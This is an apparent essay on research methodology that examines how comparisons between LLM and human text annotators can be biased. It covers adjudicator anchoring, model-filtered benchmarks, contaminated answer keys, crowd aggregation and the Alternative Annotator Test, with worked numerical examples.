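The two models disagreed with each other on 20 of the QAGS-C conflicts, and in all 20 the adjudicators decided that the summary contained a hallucination. Gemini had quoted a phrase as unsupported in 17 of them, and GPT-5 Mini had done so in the other three. Perhaps all those phrases were unsupported, but the adjudicators could also have leaned towards whichever model gave them a specific fault to look at. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

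Atasoy and colleagues still have a good case that the original labels contained real errors. On about 9% of the summaries, two models from different companies agreed with each other but not with the label, and the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 such cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. The adjudicators accepted only 1 of the 12 answers in QAGS-C where only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the label, so they did not defer to every model answer. A reader can also look for a quoted phrase in the article, which makes it more than an opinion. Even several experts can easily overlook one invented detail in a summary. When Nahum and colleagues' blind experts discussed their disagreements, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed a problem that the other had missed.

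So the labels probably had errors, and the models probably helped to find them. It is uncertain how many errors they found, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons can influence adjudicators.

### How far does a suggestion move a label?

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how a model's suggestions influence annotators in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the COVID-19 vaccine, using a codebook of 20 labels for topics such as mistrust or advice from family. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three applied it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

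The crowd applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen when it saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when it did, depending on the format. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the suggestions from influencing them. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of crowd labels, using F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the ones made with its own suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B likewise went from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came from the change in answer key.

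Showing annotators a model's suggestions also makes their labels look more reliable than they are. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were applied by all five workers when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A researcher who treats agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would prefer the labels made with suggestions.

These labels are matters of judgement, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made them worse. The suggestions may have helped some workers notice a theme they would otherwise have missed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with correct answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors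 in them.

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks one of the written rules | 31% |

Participants were good at catching errors they could see at a glance but poor at catching those that required applying the instructions, which is most of what annotators do. The study had no group without suggestions, so we can't tell how many participants would have got the hard tables wrong anyway. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, which is a reason for researchers to adjudicate disputes involving their own model only if they work blind.

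A model's explanations can sway people as well as inform them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles, and those who saw GPT-4's explanations often moved towards its answer even when that answer conflicted with the reference label. The label described the publisher as a whole, so it may not have suited every article. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was visibly inconsistent.

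Explanations can also help people judge when to rely on a model's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When they saw only the model's answer, they followed it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right and recovered from it in 27.5% of those where it was wrong. When they also saw an explanation, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

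They were still misled by about half of the wrong answers, which is enough to create an apparent lead, as in the SAFE example. An adjudicator with these rates would side with a model in 71% of disputes even if the model was right in only half of them. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators also sided with the two models 71% of the time when both disagreed with a QAGS-C label. Checking a summary against an article differs from answering an LSAT question, and these adjudicators may have been much more accurate. But a rate of 71% doesn't by itself show that the models were right more often than the labels.

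Seeing a model's labels doesn't always shift annotators' answers much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When they later worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the extra time explains why researchers are tempted to show the labels.

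A safer procedure can still include models. For *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) built a dataset at the language-learning company Duolingo for guessing a speaker's traits from one sentence, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. Annotators made their own judgement before anyone considered a model's output. They relabelled about one agreed item for every two disputed ones. A senior expert later reviewed some of the disputes and kept the annotator's label over the model's unless there was clear evidence against it. A model could still influence the labels indirectly, because GPT-4o had helped to summarise the patterns that the experts used to write the new guidelines. Annotators who follow instructions that a model helped to draft may agree with that model more for that reason alone.

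### Filtering the test and the annotators

Models can also change a test without changing any labels. Researchers building a test often ask people to check every item and discard the faulty ones, and a model can do this for much less money. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, examined the effect of using a model this way on pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. A language model passes an item if it assigns the more acceptable sentence a higher probability.

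They used 348 English pairs, each with judgements from about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each with judgements from 12 native speakers. These judgements showed which pairs people considered valid. Their main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each sentence separately and rejected a pair unless it rated the intended sentence higher.

Ten open models, all fairly small, were 18.9 points less accurate on valid pairs Gemini rejected than on those it accepted. Every automatic filter in the study rejected one French pair about a painter's materials, although 11 of the 12 speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums". Only two of the ten models got that pair right. Removing all the pairs Gemini rejected raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

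Some of this would happen with human checkers too. Pairs that a single human judge rejected were 13.7 points harder for the models, even when most other judges accepted them. But the French results suggest an additional effect. Gemini removed 426 pairs, including 341 that the speakers had accepted, and kept 27 of the 112 that the speakers had not accepted. All ten models scored higher on the Gemini-filtered set than on the human-filtered set, by an average of 3.4 points. The two filtered sets were equally easy for the English pairs and in a later test in Dutch. The models' ranking hardly changed under any filter.

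This kind of filtering favours models in comparisons with people, because it removes items that people handle well and models don't. Tang and Qu recommend sending the rejected items to human judges instead of deleting them. They also warn that a model's agreement with the labels doesn't prove that the labels are good. When the three commercial models chose directly between the two English sentences, they agreed with the human majority on at least about 94% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models caught at most 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while one human judge caught 47%.

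Researchers can filter annotators in the same way. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts, the researchers scored 44 annotator accounts against a model's labels. They had planned to remove only accounts that agreed poorly with both the model and other people, but no account met that rule. They then dropped two accounts that agreed poorly only with the model and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels. A manual review confirmed that both annotators had misunderstood the task, and kappa between the humans and the model rose only from 0.687 to 0.693. The same procedure could do harm on a task where sensible people disagree, because it would remove the annotators who differ most from the model and so raise the measured agreement with it.

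### Does it help to use a different model?

One precaution is to have a model other than the one being tested help write the answer key. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists a method in which a strong and "ideally different" model drafts the reference labels and people check them by hand.

Using one model to help write the key and testing another helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama scored 0.44 against the unassisted crowd's labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's, so it would have looked considerably better if GPT-4 had written the key, even though Llama contributed nothing to it. Similarly, nine of the ten models that benefited from the filter Tang and Qu tested came from a different developer than the filter did. A human check reduces the problem, but the experiments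 on suggestions show that much of a model's draft can remain after one.

Researchers evaluate search engines using labels that show which documents are relevant to a query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a model used both to find documents and to label them could get a nearly perfect score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) demonstrated the effect with UMBRELA, a relevance judge built on a language model. UMBRELA ranked search systems that didn't use it much as human judges did. The study then reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's own ratings. This inflated the systems' UMBRELA scores, and UMBRELA no longer agreed with human judges about which of the top systems was better.

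### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Annotators can also submit model output without the researchers knowing. In two papers from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues reported that crowd workers widely used language models for writing tasks, and looked for ways to prevent it. Workers gain less from asking a chatbot when they only have to click a label, but many studies also require a written explanation. Nahum and colleagues required one and, on the advice of Veselovsky and colleagues, disabled right-clicking and the keyboard shortcut for copying. Their workers' agreement was near random, which suggests that few were consulting a capable model, since GPT-4's answers to four different prompts agreed with each other 85% of the time.

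Which side benefits when workers copy labels from the model depends on how the workers' labels are used. If they are being compared with the model's labels, and independent experts wrote the answer key, copying shrinks the measured gap, whichever side is ahead. For example, if the model is 10 points more accurate than workers who do their own reading, and workers copy 30% of their labels from it, the measured gap falls to 7 points.

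If the workers write the key, copying the model's answers favours the model and can reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose a task has two labels, people are right 85% of the time and the model 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Each text in the key has one worker's label.

| | Key written by people | 30% of the key copied from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's measured accuracy | 74.5% | 73.5% |
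| The model's measured accuracy | 71.0% | 79.7% |

The person is more accurate in both columns but appears six points worse in the second. A majority vote among several workers may not solve this, because workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to copy the same mistakes.

### Answer keys in the training data

A published answer key can also end up in a model's training data. Suppose again that there are two labels and that the key and the model make mistakes independently. If the key is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, the model's measured accuracy is 74%. If the model has memorised the published labels for a fifth of the texts, it matches the key on all of those and its measured accuracy rises to 79.2%, although it is no more accurate on new texts. Crowd workers have no such advantage, so the comparison with them is biased in the model's favour.

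Nahum and colleagues argue that memorised labels would have made their models worse at finding errors, and they are right. Only disagreements with the original labels are rechecked, so if a model repeats a wrong label it has memorised, nobody rechecks that item. Memorisation would therefore also hide any difference in accuracy between the model and the original annotators, whichever was better. But it would still inflate the model's score, because every memorised mistake would count as a correct answer. The four datasets appeared between 2019 and 2022, before GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the labels. It can't have only repeated them, because it differed from them on 27% of the items.

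*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises researchers to keep the reference labels out of the training data and the examples in the prompt, where they can leak just as easily. Labels that were unpublished when the model was trained are the safest. Gilardi and colleagues' labels for tweets from January 2023 met this condition for GPT-3.5-turbo, but they don't meet it for a model trained after the researchers shared their data.

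## Does the result depend on which people the model is compared with?

Even if experts write an answer key without seeing any model's output, and nobody publishes it, whether a model beats people on that key depends on which people take the test. Researchers choose whom to recruit, how much to pay and train them, and what software to give them. They also choose how many people label each text. They can score each person separately or combine the labels first, and that choice alone can determine whether the model scores higher than the people.

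### One worker or three

Suppose three crowd workers each choose the right one of two labels for 75% of texts, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of texts, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%, so their majority vote is right on 84.4%. A model that is right on 80% is 5 points more accurate than each worker but over 4 points less accurate than their majority vote. With five such workers, the majority vote would be right on 89.6%.

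Voting helps this much only if the workers make different mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of the texts are sarcastic, and that each worker gets 87.5% of the plain texts right but only 25% of the sarcastic ones. Each worker is still right on 75% of all the texts. Their majority vote is right on 95.7% of the plain texts but only 15.6% of the sarcastic ones, because a vote among people who are usually wrong is wrong even more often. The vote's overall accuracy is 79.7%, about the same as the model's.

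Gilardi and colleagues reported the model's 25-point lead over individual workers, whose labels they did not combine. That is the right comparison for a researcher who would otherwise buy one label per text. A researcher who would buy three and take a vote needs to know whether the model beats the vote. At that study's prices, three labels would have cost about 27 cents per text and the model's label less than a third of a cent, so a model that does slightly worse than the vote may still be the better purchase.

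### A well-run crowd

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, argue that early studies compared models with badly run crowd work. They list ten earlier comparisons. In seven, the researchers collected no new crowd labels. It is common practice when building a dataset to check the work by hand and remove careless workers along the way, but the researchers did not do this in any of the ten.

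Their own study gave crowd workers better conditions. The task was to label 3,177 pieces of sentences from 200 biomedical abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Workers had to be in the United States and have at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. They then watched a tutorial, read the instructions and labelled a practice abstract for $1. The researchers aimed to pay at least $10 an hour and released the abstracts in four batches. After each batch, one researcher labelled ten abstracts, used them to look for weak workers, and barred those who kept making mistakes or seemed to be submitting junk.

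Half of the qualified workers used a basic web page, and the other half used an advanced one with a colour-coded overview and a timer that blocked hasty submissions. Each group supplied 20 labels per item. GPT-4 received the same written instructions and full abstracts as the workers. Its label for each item was the majority answer from five runs. One biomedical expert, who had helped to design the labelling scheme, supplied the reference labels.

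These are the results for the advanced page.

| Source of the final label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd, majority vote | 44.2% |
| Crowd, majority vote without the barred workers | 49.0% |
| Crowd, one-coin Dawid-Skene | 51.7% |
| Crowd, one-coin Dawid-Skene without the barred workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| A second expert | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and the crowd, one-coin Dawid-Skene without the barred workers | 87.5% |

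Most workers matched the expert on only 20% to 30% of items, so careless workers could outvote careful ones in a simple vote. One-coin Dawid-Skene estimates each worker's accuracy from the labels themselves. It makes a first guess at the answers, measures how often each worker agrees with them, gives more weight to the workers who agree more often, and repeats this until the answers stop changing. If a worker is right with probability p and is equally likely to choose any of the other four labels when wrong, that worker's vote multiplies the odds of the chosen label, compared with any other label, by 4p/(1 − p). This factor is 16 for a worker who is right 80% of the time and 1.33 for one who is right 25% of the time, so one careful worker can outweigh nine careless ones who all agree.

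The method was only 51.7% accurate when it used everyone's labels, possibly because it can go wrong if its first guess reflects mainly careless work. Accuracy rose by 30 points when the researchers removed all labels from the 70 barred workers.

GPT-4's lead over this crowd was therefore 39 points or 2, depending on how the researchers processed the labels after collecting them. By the limit on shared errors, the smaller lead (2.1 points) could reverse if the biomedical expert was wrong on just over 1% of items. When the first author reviewed 200 of GPT-4's disagreements with the expert, 41% involved text that could reasonably take either of two labels.

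The 81.5% is also a favorable figure for the crowd, because it was the best result from 48 combinations of web page, voting method and rule for dropping workers. The researchers used the expert's labels to identify the best combination, and a team without those labels might have chosen a much worse one. No combination using the basic page scored above 67.5%.

He and colleagues also tried adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's as if it were one more worker. The combination beat GPT-4 alone with only two of eight voting methods, both on the advanced page. A simple majority vote reached only 58.3%. The best result, 87.5%, was higher than the second expert's score, although it was again the best of many combinations. The crowd helped mainly by identifying findings that GPT-4 had labeled as something else. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a crowd may have less to add to a newer model. The crowd cost $4,508,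 compared with $122 for GPT-4.

### Students and experts

Mechanical Turk workers are fairly easy to outperform, but several studies have found that models also outperform people with more education or training. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) recruited students from a Spanish university and gave them incentives to do well. The students coded 210 full-length Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off towns' debts. They had to list and count the towns in each article, decide whether it criticised a local government, and identify who made the criticism and whom it targeted. Expert coders wrote the answer key after careful discussion.

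The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between 2022 and 2024. The models outperformed the students on all five tasks, and the more advanced models did so by larger margins. The models did better on long, difficult articles than the students did on shorter, simpler ones. They also outperformed the better-performing half of the students.

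Some of this advantage may come from background knowledge. To decide whether an article criticises Barcelona's city government, a reader may have to distinguish it from the provincial administration, sometimes by recognising the politicians involved. A model trained on a lot of Spanish news may know them when a student doesn't. This advantage matters to a researcher who would otherwise hire such students, but beating the better half of the students individually doesn't show that the models would beat a vote among three of them.

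*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares models and crowd workers with experts on several components of empathy in conversations. The models agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on every component where the experts substantially agreed with each other. Measuring the experts' agreement makes this result more convincing because it shows that the models did better than the crowd on the questions with the most dependable answers. Experts agreed more about clear, observable behaviour than about subjective qualities, and the models were generally reliable where the experts agreed.

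In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025), GPT-4 was more accurate than even the experts' pooled labels at identifying a politician's party from a tweet. The correct answers for this task are on record.

A model can be more accurate than individual annotators but less accurate than annotators whose work is reviewed. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025) had graduate students copy the settings of brain scans, such as the strength of the magnet, from 44 research papers. Senior researchers then reviewed the students' work. GPT-4o got 95.6% of the settings right and the students got 94.2%, but after review the human answers were 99.6% correct.

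The gap between GPT-4o and the students is too small to mean much, partly because the researchers counted items differently for each. An image size given as three numbers was one item for the students and three for GPT-4o, so a student who got one number wrong received no credit for the other two. The reviewed labels' score of 99.6% is not independent either, since the answer key was developed from those labels. Still, the review probably removed most of the students' mistakes, and a laboratory that always reviews its students' work should compare a model with the reviewed version.

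### Do models agree more with experts or with everyone else?

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 20 existing datasets. They prompted the models with the original annotators' instructions, where available, and compared the models' answers with the annotators' labels. On tasks that asked for a rating on a scale, every model's ratings correlated more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features of a text while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this speculative.

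Another possible explanation is that the experts and non-experts were rating different texts. The averages come from different datasets, and researchers may hire experts mainly for harder tasks. One safety dataset, which uses categories instead of ratings, has labels from both groups. GPT-4o's kappa on it was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd. Both values are below chance agreement, and they give no sign that the model was closer to the non-experts. But if models do generally agree more with non-experts, a model's score against a crowd's labels will overstate how well it meets an expert's standards.

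The researchers estimated a human ceiling for several of the datasets by comparing individual annotators with the combined label of the whole group, and most models fell short of it. This comparison favours the people, because each person's label is part of the combined one. The three workers in the first example are each right on 75% of texts but match their majority vote on 81.3%. The model is right on 80% but matches the same vote on only 70.6%, so it looks more than 10 points worse than a worker when it is 5 points better. A fair test would score the worker and the model against the labels of the same other people.

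Human annotators can be a weak baseline even after training. The 24 linguistics students in the study by Imamovic and colleagues had practised for a semester, but they matched the experienced linguist's categories less closely than the models did. On the simpler question of whether a sentence was evaluative at all, the difference almost disappeared, with an alpha of 0.30 for the students and between 0.30 and 0.35 for the models. The talks were in English, and none of the students was a native speaker. The researchers attribute part of the low agreement to language skills, tiredness and lack of interest. They also say that results varied depending on which students had labelled a talk, so another class might have done noticeably better or worse.

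The students and the models did not have quite the same instructions. The students had discussed difficult examples in class, and the models' final prompt listed typical words for each category.

### Why models do better where people disagree

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared models with people across many languages. Human annotators marked the errors in machine translations and gave each translation a score. The models did the same task with an adapted version of the annotators' guidelines. There was no answer key, so the researchers measured how well the human annotators agreed with each other, then replaced one of them with a model and measured agreement again.

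One of their datasets covers 14 language pairs and several types of text, which gives 44 combinations.

| Model | Agrees with people significantly more than they agree with each other | Significantly less | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 23 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 28 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 32 | 9 |

Gemini was ahead in 4 of 12 language pairs on literary texts, but in only 1 of 14 on news.

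The models tended to do well where the people did badly. In a separate set of 70 language pairs, professional annotators agreed with each other notably less on translations between two languages other than English. On these translations, three of the four models agreed with the annotators significantly more than the annotators agreed with each other.

A model can appear to outperform human annotators because one of them did careless work. Suppose a task has two labels, and person A is right on 90% of texts while person B guesses. They agree with each other on 50% of texts. A model that is right on 80% agrees with A on 74% of texts and with B on 50%, for an average of 62%. That is 12 points higher than the agreement between the two people, even though person A is more accurate than the model.

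Something similar may have happened with translations from English into Hindi and Thai. Two rounds of human annotation agreed with each other no more often than chance would produce, and Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect a problem with one of the rounds and suggest using models to flag such cases. They also warn against concluding that a model can replace people whose labels are so unreliable. Gemini's closer agreement with one round doesn't prove that round was better, since Gemini and those annotators may have made the same errors.

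### Errors that all go the same way

An annotator's accuracy doesn't show how its mistakes will affect later analysis. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comments are hostile and that two models each mislabel 100. One misses 50 hostile comments and raises 50 false alarms, so it still counts 200. The other misses none and raises 100 false alarms, so it counts 300. Both are 90% accurate, but the second overstates hostility by half. In general,

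error in the measured share = (false alarms − misses) / number of texts

Labelling more comments won't shrink this error if the model keeps making mistakes at the same rates.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of hate speech on TikTok, recruited eight crowd workers, tested them on 50 comments, and kept six. The workers answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. An earlier group, who had answered a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, had agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). The six workers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments that they all labelled. The new questions probably improved agreement, and the screening may have too.

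The expert who relabelled 120 of the comments answered the same two questions. The models also had the same questions and guidelines, and nobody saw the videos that the comments were about. The expert labelled 36 comments hostile. The counts below follow from the figures in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*

| | Agreed with the expert | Hostile, but not according to the expert | Hostile only according to the expert | Total labelled hostile |
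|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 106 (88.3%) | 8 | 6 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 | 91 (75.8%) | 26 | 3 | 59 |

Individual workers gave the same label as the expert about 85% of the time, more often than Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. Judged by the expert's labels, the model made about twice as many mistakes as the workers' majority vote, but its count of hostile comments was off by 23, compared with only 2 for the majority vote. If the model's 29 mistakes had been split almost evenly between false alarms and misses, it would have counted about 36 hostile comments.

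The expert's notes suggest that Qwen3.5 raised false alarms because it sometimes treated short, vague comments as being about immigrants, and because it treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards people. GPT-5.2 seems to have been more balanced. The researchers trained smaller programs on each set of labels. Those trained on human labels averaged about 2.1 false alarms per miss, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5.2's labels and 3.2 for Qwen3.5's.

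A model whose mistakes roughly balance overall can still favor one label on a particular topic. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 gave the hostile label 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 gave it 55 points more often. Suppose 20% of the comments under each of two parties' videos are hostile, whatever their topic. Half of the first party's comments are about the border, compared with a tenth of the second party's. If a model wrongly flags half of the harmless border comments and gets everything else right, it will label 40% of the first party's comments hostile and 24% of the second party's, even though the true rates are equal.

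People also lean in one direction. In the main round of the TikTok study, individual workers labelled between 16% and 37% of comments hostile. Combining several workers' labels lets some of these differences cancel out, whereas one model applies the same tendency to every comment. Adding another model may not help, since both models overcounted hostility at the border.

The annotator that is less accurate on individual items can still produce more accurate label totals. This table, calculated from the published error rates, shows how far GPT-4 and the best version of the crowd in the study by He and colleagues overcounted or undercounted each of the four main labels.

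| Label | GPT-4 (83.6% accurate) | Crowd (81.5% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | +6% | −12% |
| Purpose | +69% | +24% |
| Method | +12% | +21% |
| Finding | −20% | −6% |

The crowd's labels gave a more accurate total for how much of an abstract reports findings, but GPT-4's total was closer for background and for method.

When a label is rare, most mistakes can go in the same direction even if the model has no bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are hostile and a model mislabels 10% of each kind. It misses 10 hostile comments and wrongly labels 90 others hostile, so it labels 180 comments hostile in total.

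One-sided errors can also change a ranking. In the translation study, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The instructions required a score of zero for translations in the wrong variety. The human annotators did so consistently, with an alpha above 0.9, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate. A developer relying on the models' scores could have chosen a system that wrote in the wrong variety over one that wrote imperfect Egyptian Arabic.

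High agreement among models doesn't rule out a consistent error. *Comparing large language models and human annotators* (2025) reports that models rated emotional intensity more reliably than people did, but that people gave significantly higher ratings. Either group could be wrong, because these ratings have no answer key. But a study that switched from human to model raters halfway through would seem to show a drop in emotional intensity even if there was none.

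Random mistakes that fall evenly on every group mostly make differences between groups harder to detect. One-sided mistakes can create false differences, but researchers can correct for them by having an expert label a random sample, subtracting the misses from the false alarms, and adjusting the total. They need to do this separately for each group. In the two-party example, checking 200 random comments from each party would remove the false 16-point gap, give or take about 6 points.

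## How is a model tested when people's answers are the only standard?

Researchers can use an expert's labels to correct a model's totals only if they can treat the expert as right. On many tasks, several people label each text and nobody's labels are treated as more authoritative than the others', so researchers can only measure how well the model's labels agree with the group's. Replacement tests do this by scoring the model and the people in the same way.

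### Leaving out one annotator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out each person in turn and check whether that person or the model agrees more with the remaining annotators. Agreement on each item is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label.

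Here are five invented tweets about Section 230. The fifth is the sarcastic one about hiring a lawyer.

| Tweet | A | B | C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | negative | negative | positive | negative |
| 3 | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative | positive |

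Leave out A. On tweet 3, B and C both chose "positive", so the model matches both of them and A matches neither. On tweet 5, A matches both and the model matches neither. On the other three tweets A and the model fit equally well. Two figures summarise the comparison:

p(model) = share of items on which the model fits at least as well as the person

p(person) = share of items on which the person fits at least as well as the model

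Ties count for both sides, so each figure is 4 out of 5. Leaving out B or C gives the same result, with one win, one loss and three ties for the model.

The model doesn't have to do better than the person to win. Because its labels are so much cheaper, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure. The model wins if p(model) is greater than p(person) − ε by more than chance would explain. They check this with a t-test:

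t = (p(person) − p(model) − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A strongly negative t gives a small p-value, which counts as a win for the model. With three people, the model has three chances to win by luck, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is used to lower the usual threshold of 0.05. For the model to win at all, the smallest of the three p-values must be below about 0.009, the middle one below 0.018, or the largest below 0.027. If the largest is below its threshold, all three count as wins. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

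Suppose 100 tweets show the same pattern as the five above. Compared with each person, the model then fits better on 20 tweets, worse on 20 and equally well on 60. If ε is 0.1, t is about −1.6 and the p-value about 0.06, so the model beats none of the three people and fails. If ε is 0.2, t is about −3.1 and the p-value about 0.001, so it beats all three and passes. The recommended ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts. With the same labels, the model would therefore fail if A, B and C were crowd workers and pass if they were experts.

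### Which models passed?

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models could not process images, so they were not tested on the two tasks that required images. These are the results with a plain prompt.

| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
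| Sentiment about food, service and so on | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of articles on climate change | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts for chatbots | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| How two associated words are related | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
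| Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |

The models passed 25 of 56 tests. Against experts they passed only 2 of 18, even with the larger allowance, although the experts were also doing different tasks. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on the news summaries.

An overall result can hide a lot of variation, so a researcher who wants labels for one particular feature can't rely on it. On the skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with questions about shape, such as asymmetry. Experts judged the replies to queer youth on ten qualities. All six models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four others, which tended to need more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

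A model can also pass by giving nearly everything the same label. Experts gave the news summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on most of the tasks, passed the test for factual consistency because it also gave the top score very often. A program that always gave the top score would pass too, since it would tie with the experts on most summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels when one label dominates.

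Ties also complicate the score for ranking models, which is p(model) averaged over all the people. GPT-4o scored 0.93 for sentiment in restaurant reviews, meaning that its labels fitted at least as well as a random annotator's 93% of the time. Because it includes ties, this score is easy to misread as winning 93% of the time. On the five tweets, the model scores 0.8, but so does every person it is compared with.

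### How much worse can a passing model be?

The allowance can be converted into accuracy for a simple case. Take three people who label texts with one of two labels, are equally accurate, and make independent mistakes. Then

p(person) − p(model) = (2g − 1) × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)

where g is the accuracy of each person. The multiplier is the same one that shrinks the gap when the expert labels contain errors, because the remaining annotators are serving as an imperfect answer key. If the people are experts who are right 90% of the time, the multiplier is 0.8, and an allowance of 0.2 covers a deficit of up to 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percentage points. With enough items, a model that is right only slightly more than 65% of the time could pass. For crowd workers who are right 75% of the time, an allowance of 0.1 covers a deficit of 20 points.

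The test is stricter with small samples, because the model's deficit has to be clearly smaller than the allowance. Even so, with 200 items, a model that is right 80% of the time would usually pass against those experts while making twice as many mistakes as they do. Collecting more items would make it more likely to pass, as it would for any model whose deficit is within the allowance.

The published results depend heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models. With an allowance above 0.3, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset, but below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset except the star ratings. These results give little evidence that the models fitted the group better than its own members did. Most of the passes show only that the models were close enough to justify the savings from using them.

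That may be all a researcher needs. Someone with 50,000 reviews to sort might accept a few more mistakes to save thousands of dollars. But experts get the largest allowance because they are expensive, and they often work on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider when choosing an allowance.

Weak annotators are easier to beat, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could recruit them on purpose. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other, and to use a smaller allowance and more items if agreement was low.

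### Testing whether a model outperforms people

An appendix to the same paper adapts the test for studies that aim to show that a model outperforms people. It replaces the remaining annotators with known correct answers, such as an exam's answer key, and sets the allowance to zero.

In its example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model fails the test because it beats only one of the three, a winning rate of 0.33, even though a comparison with their average of 60 would favour it.

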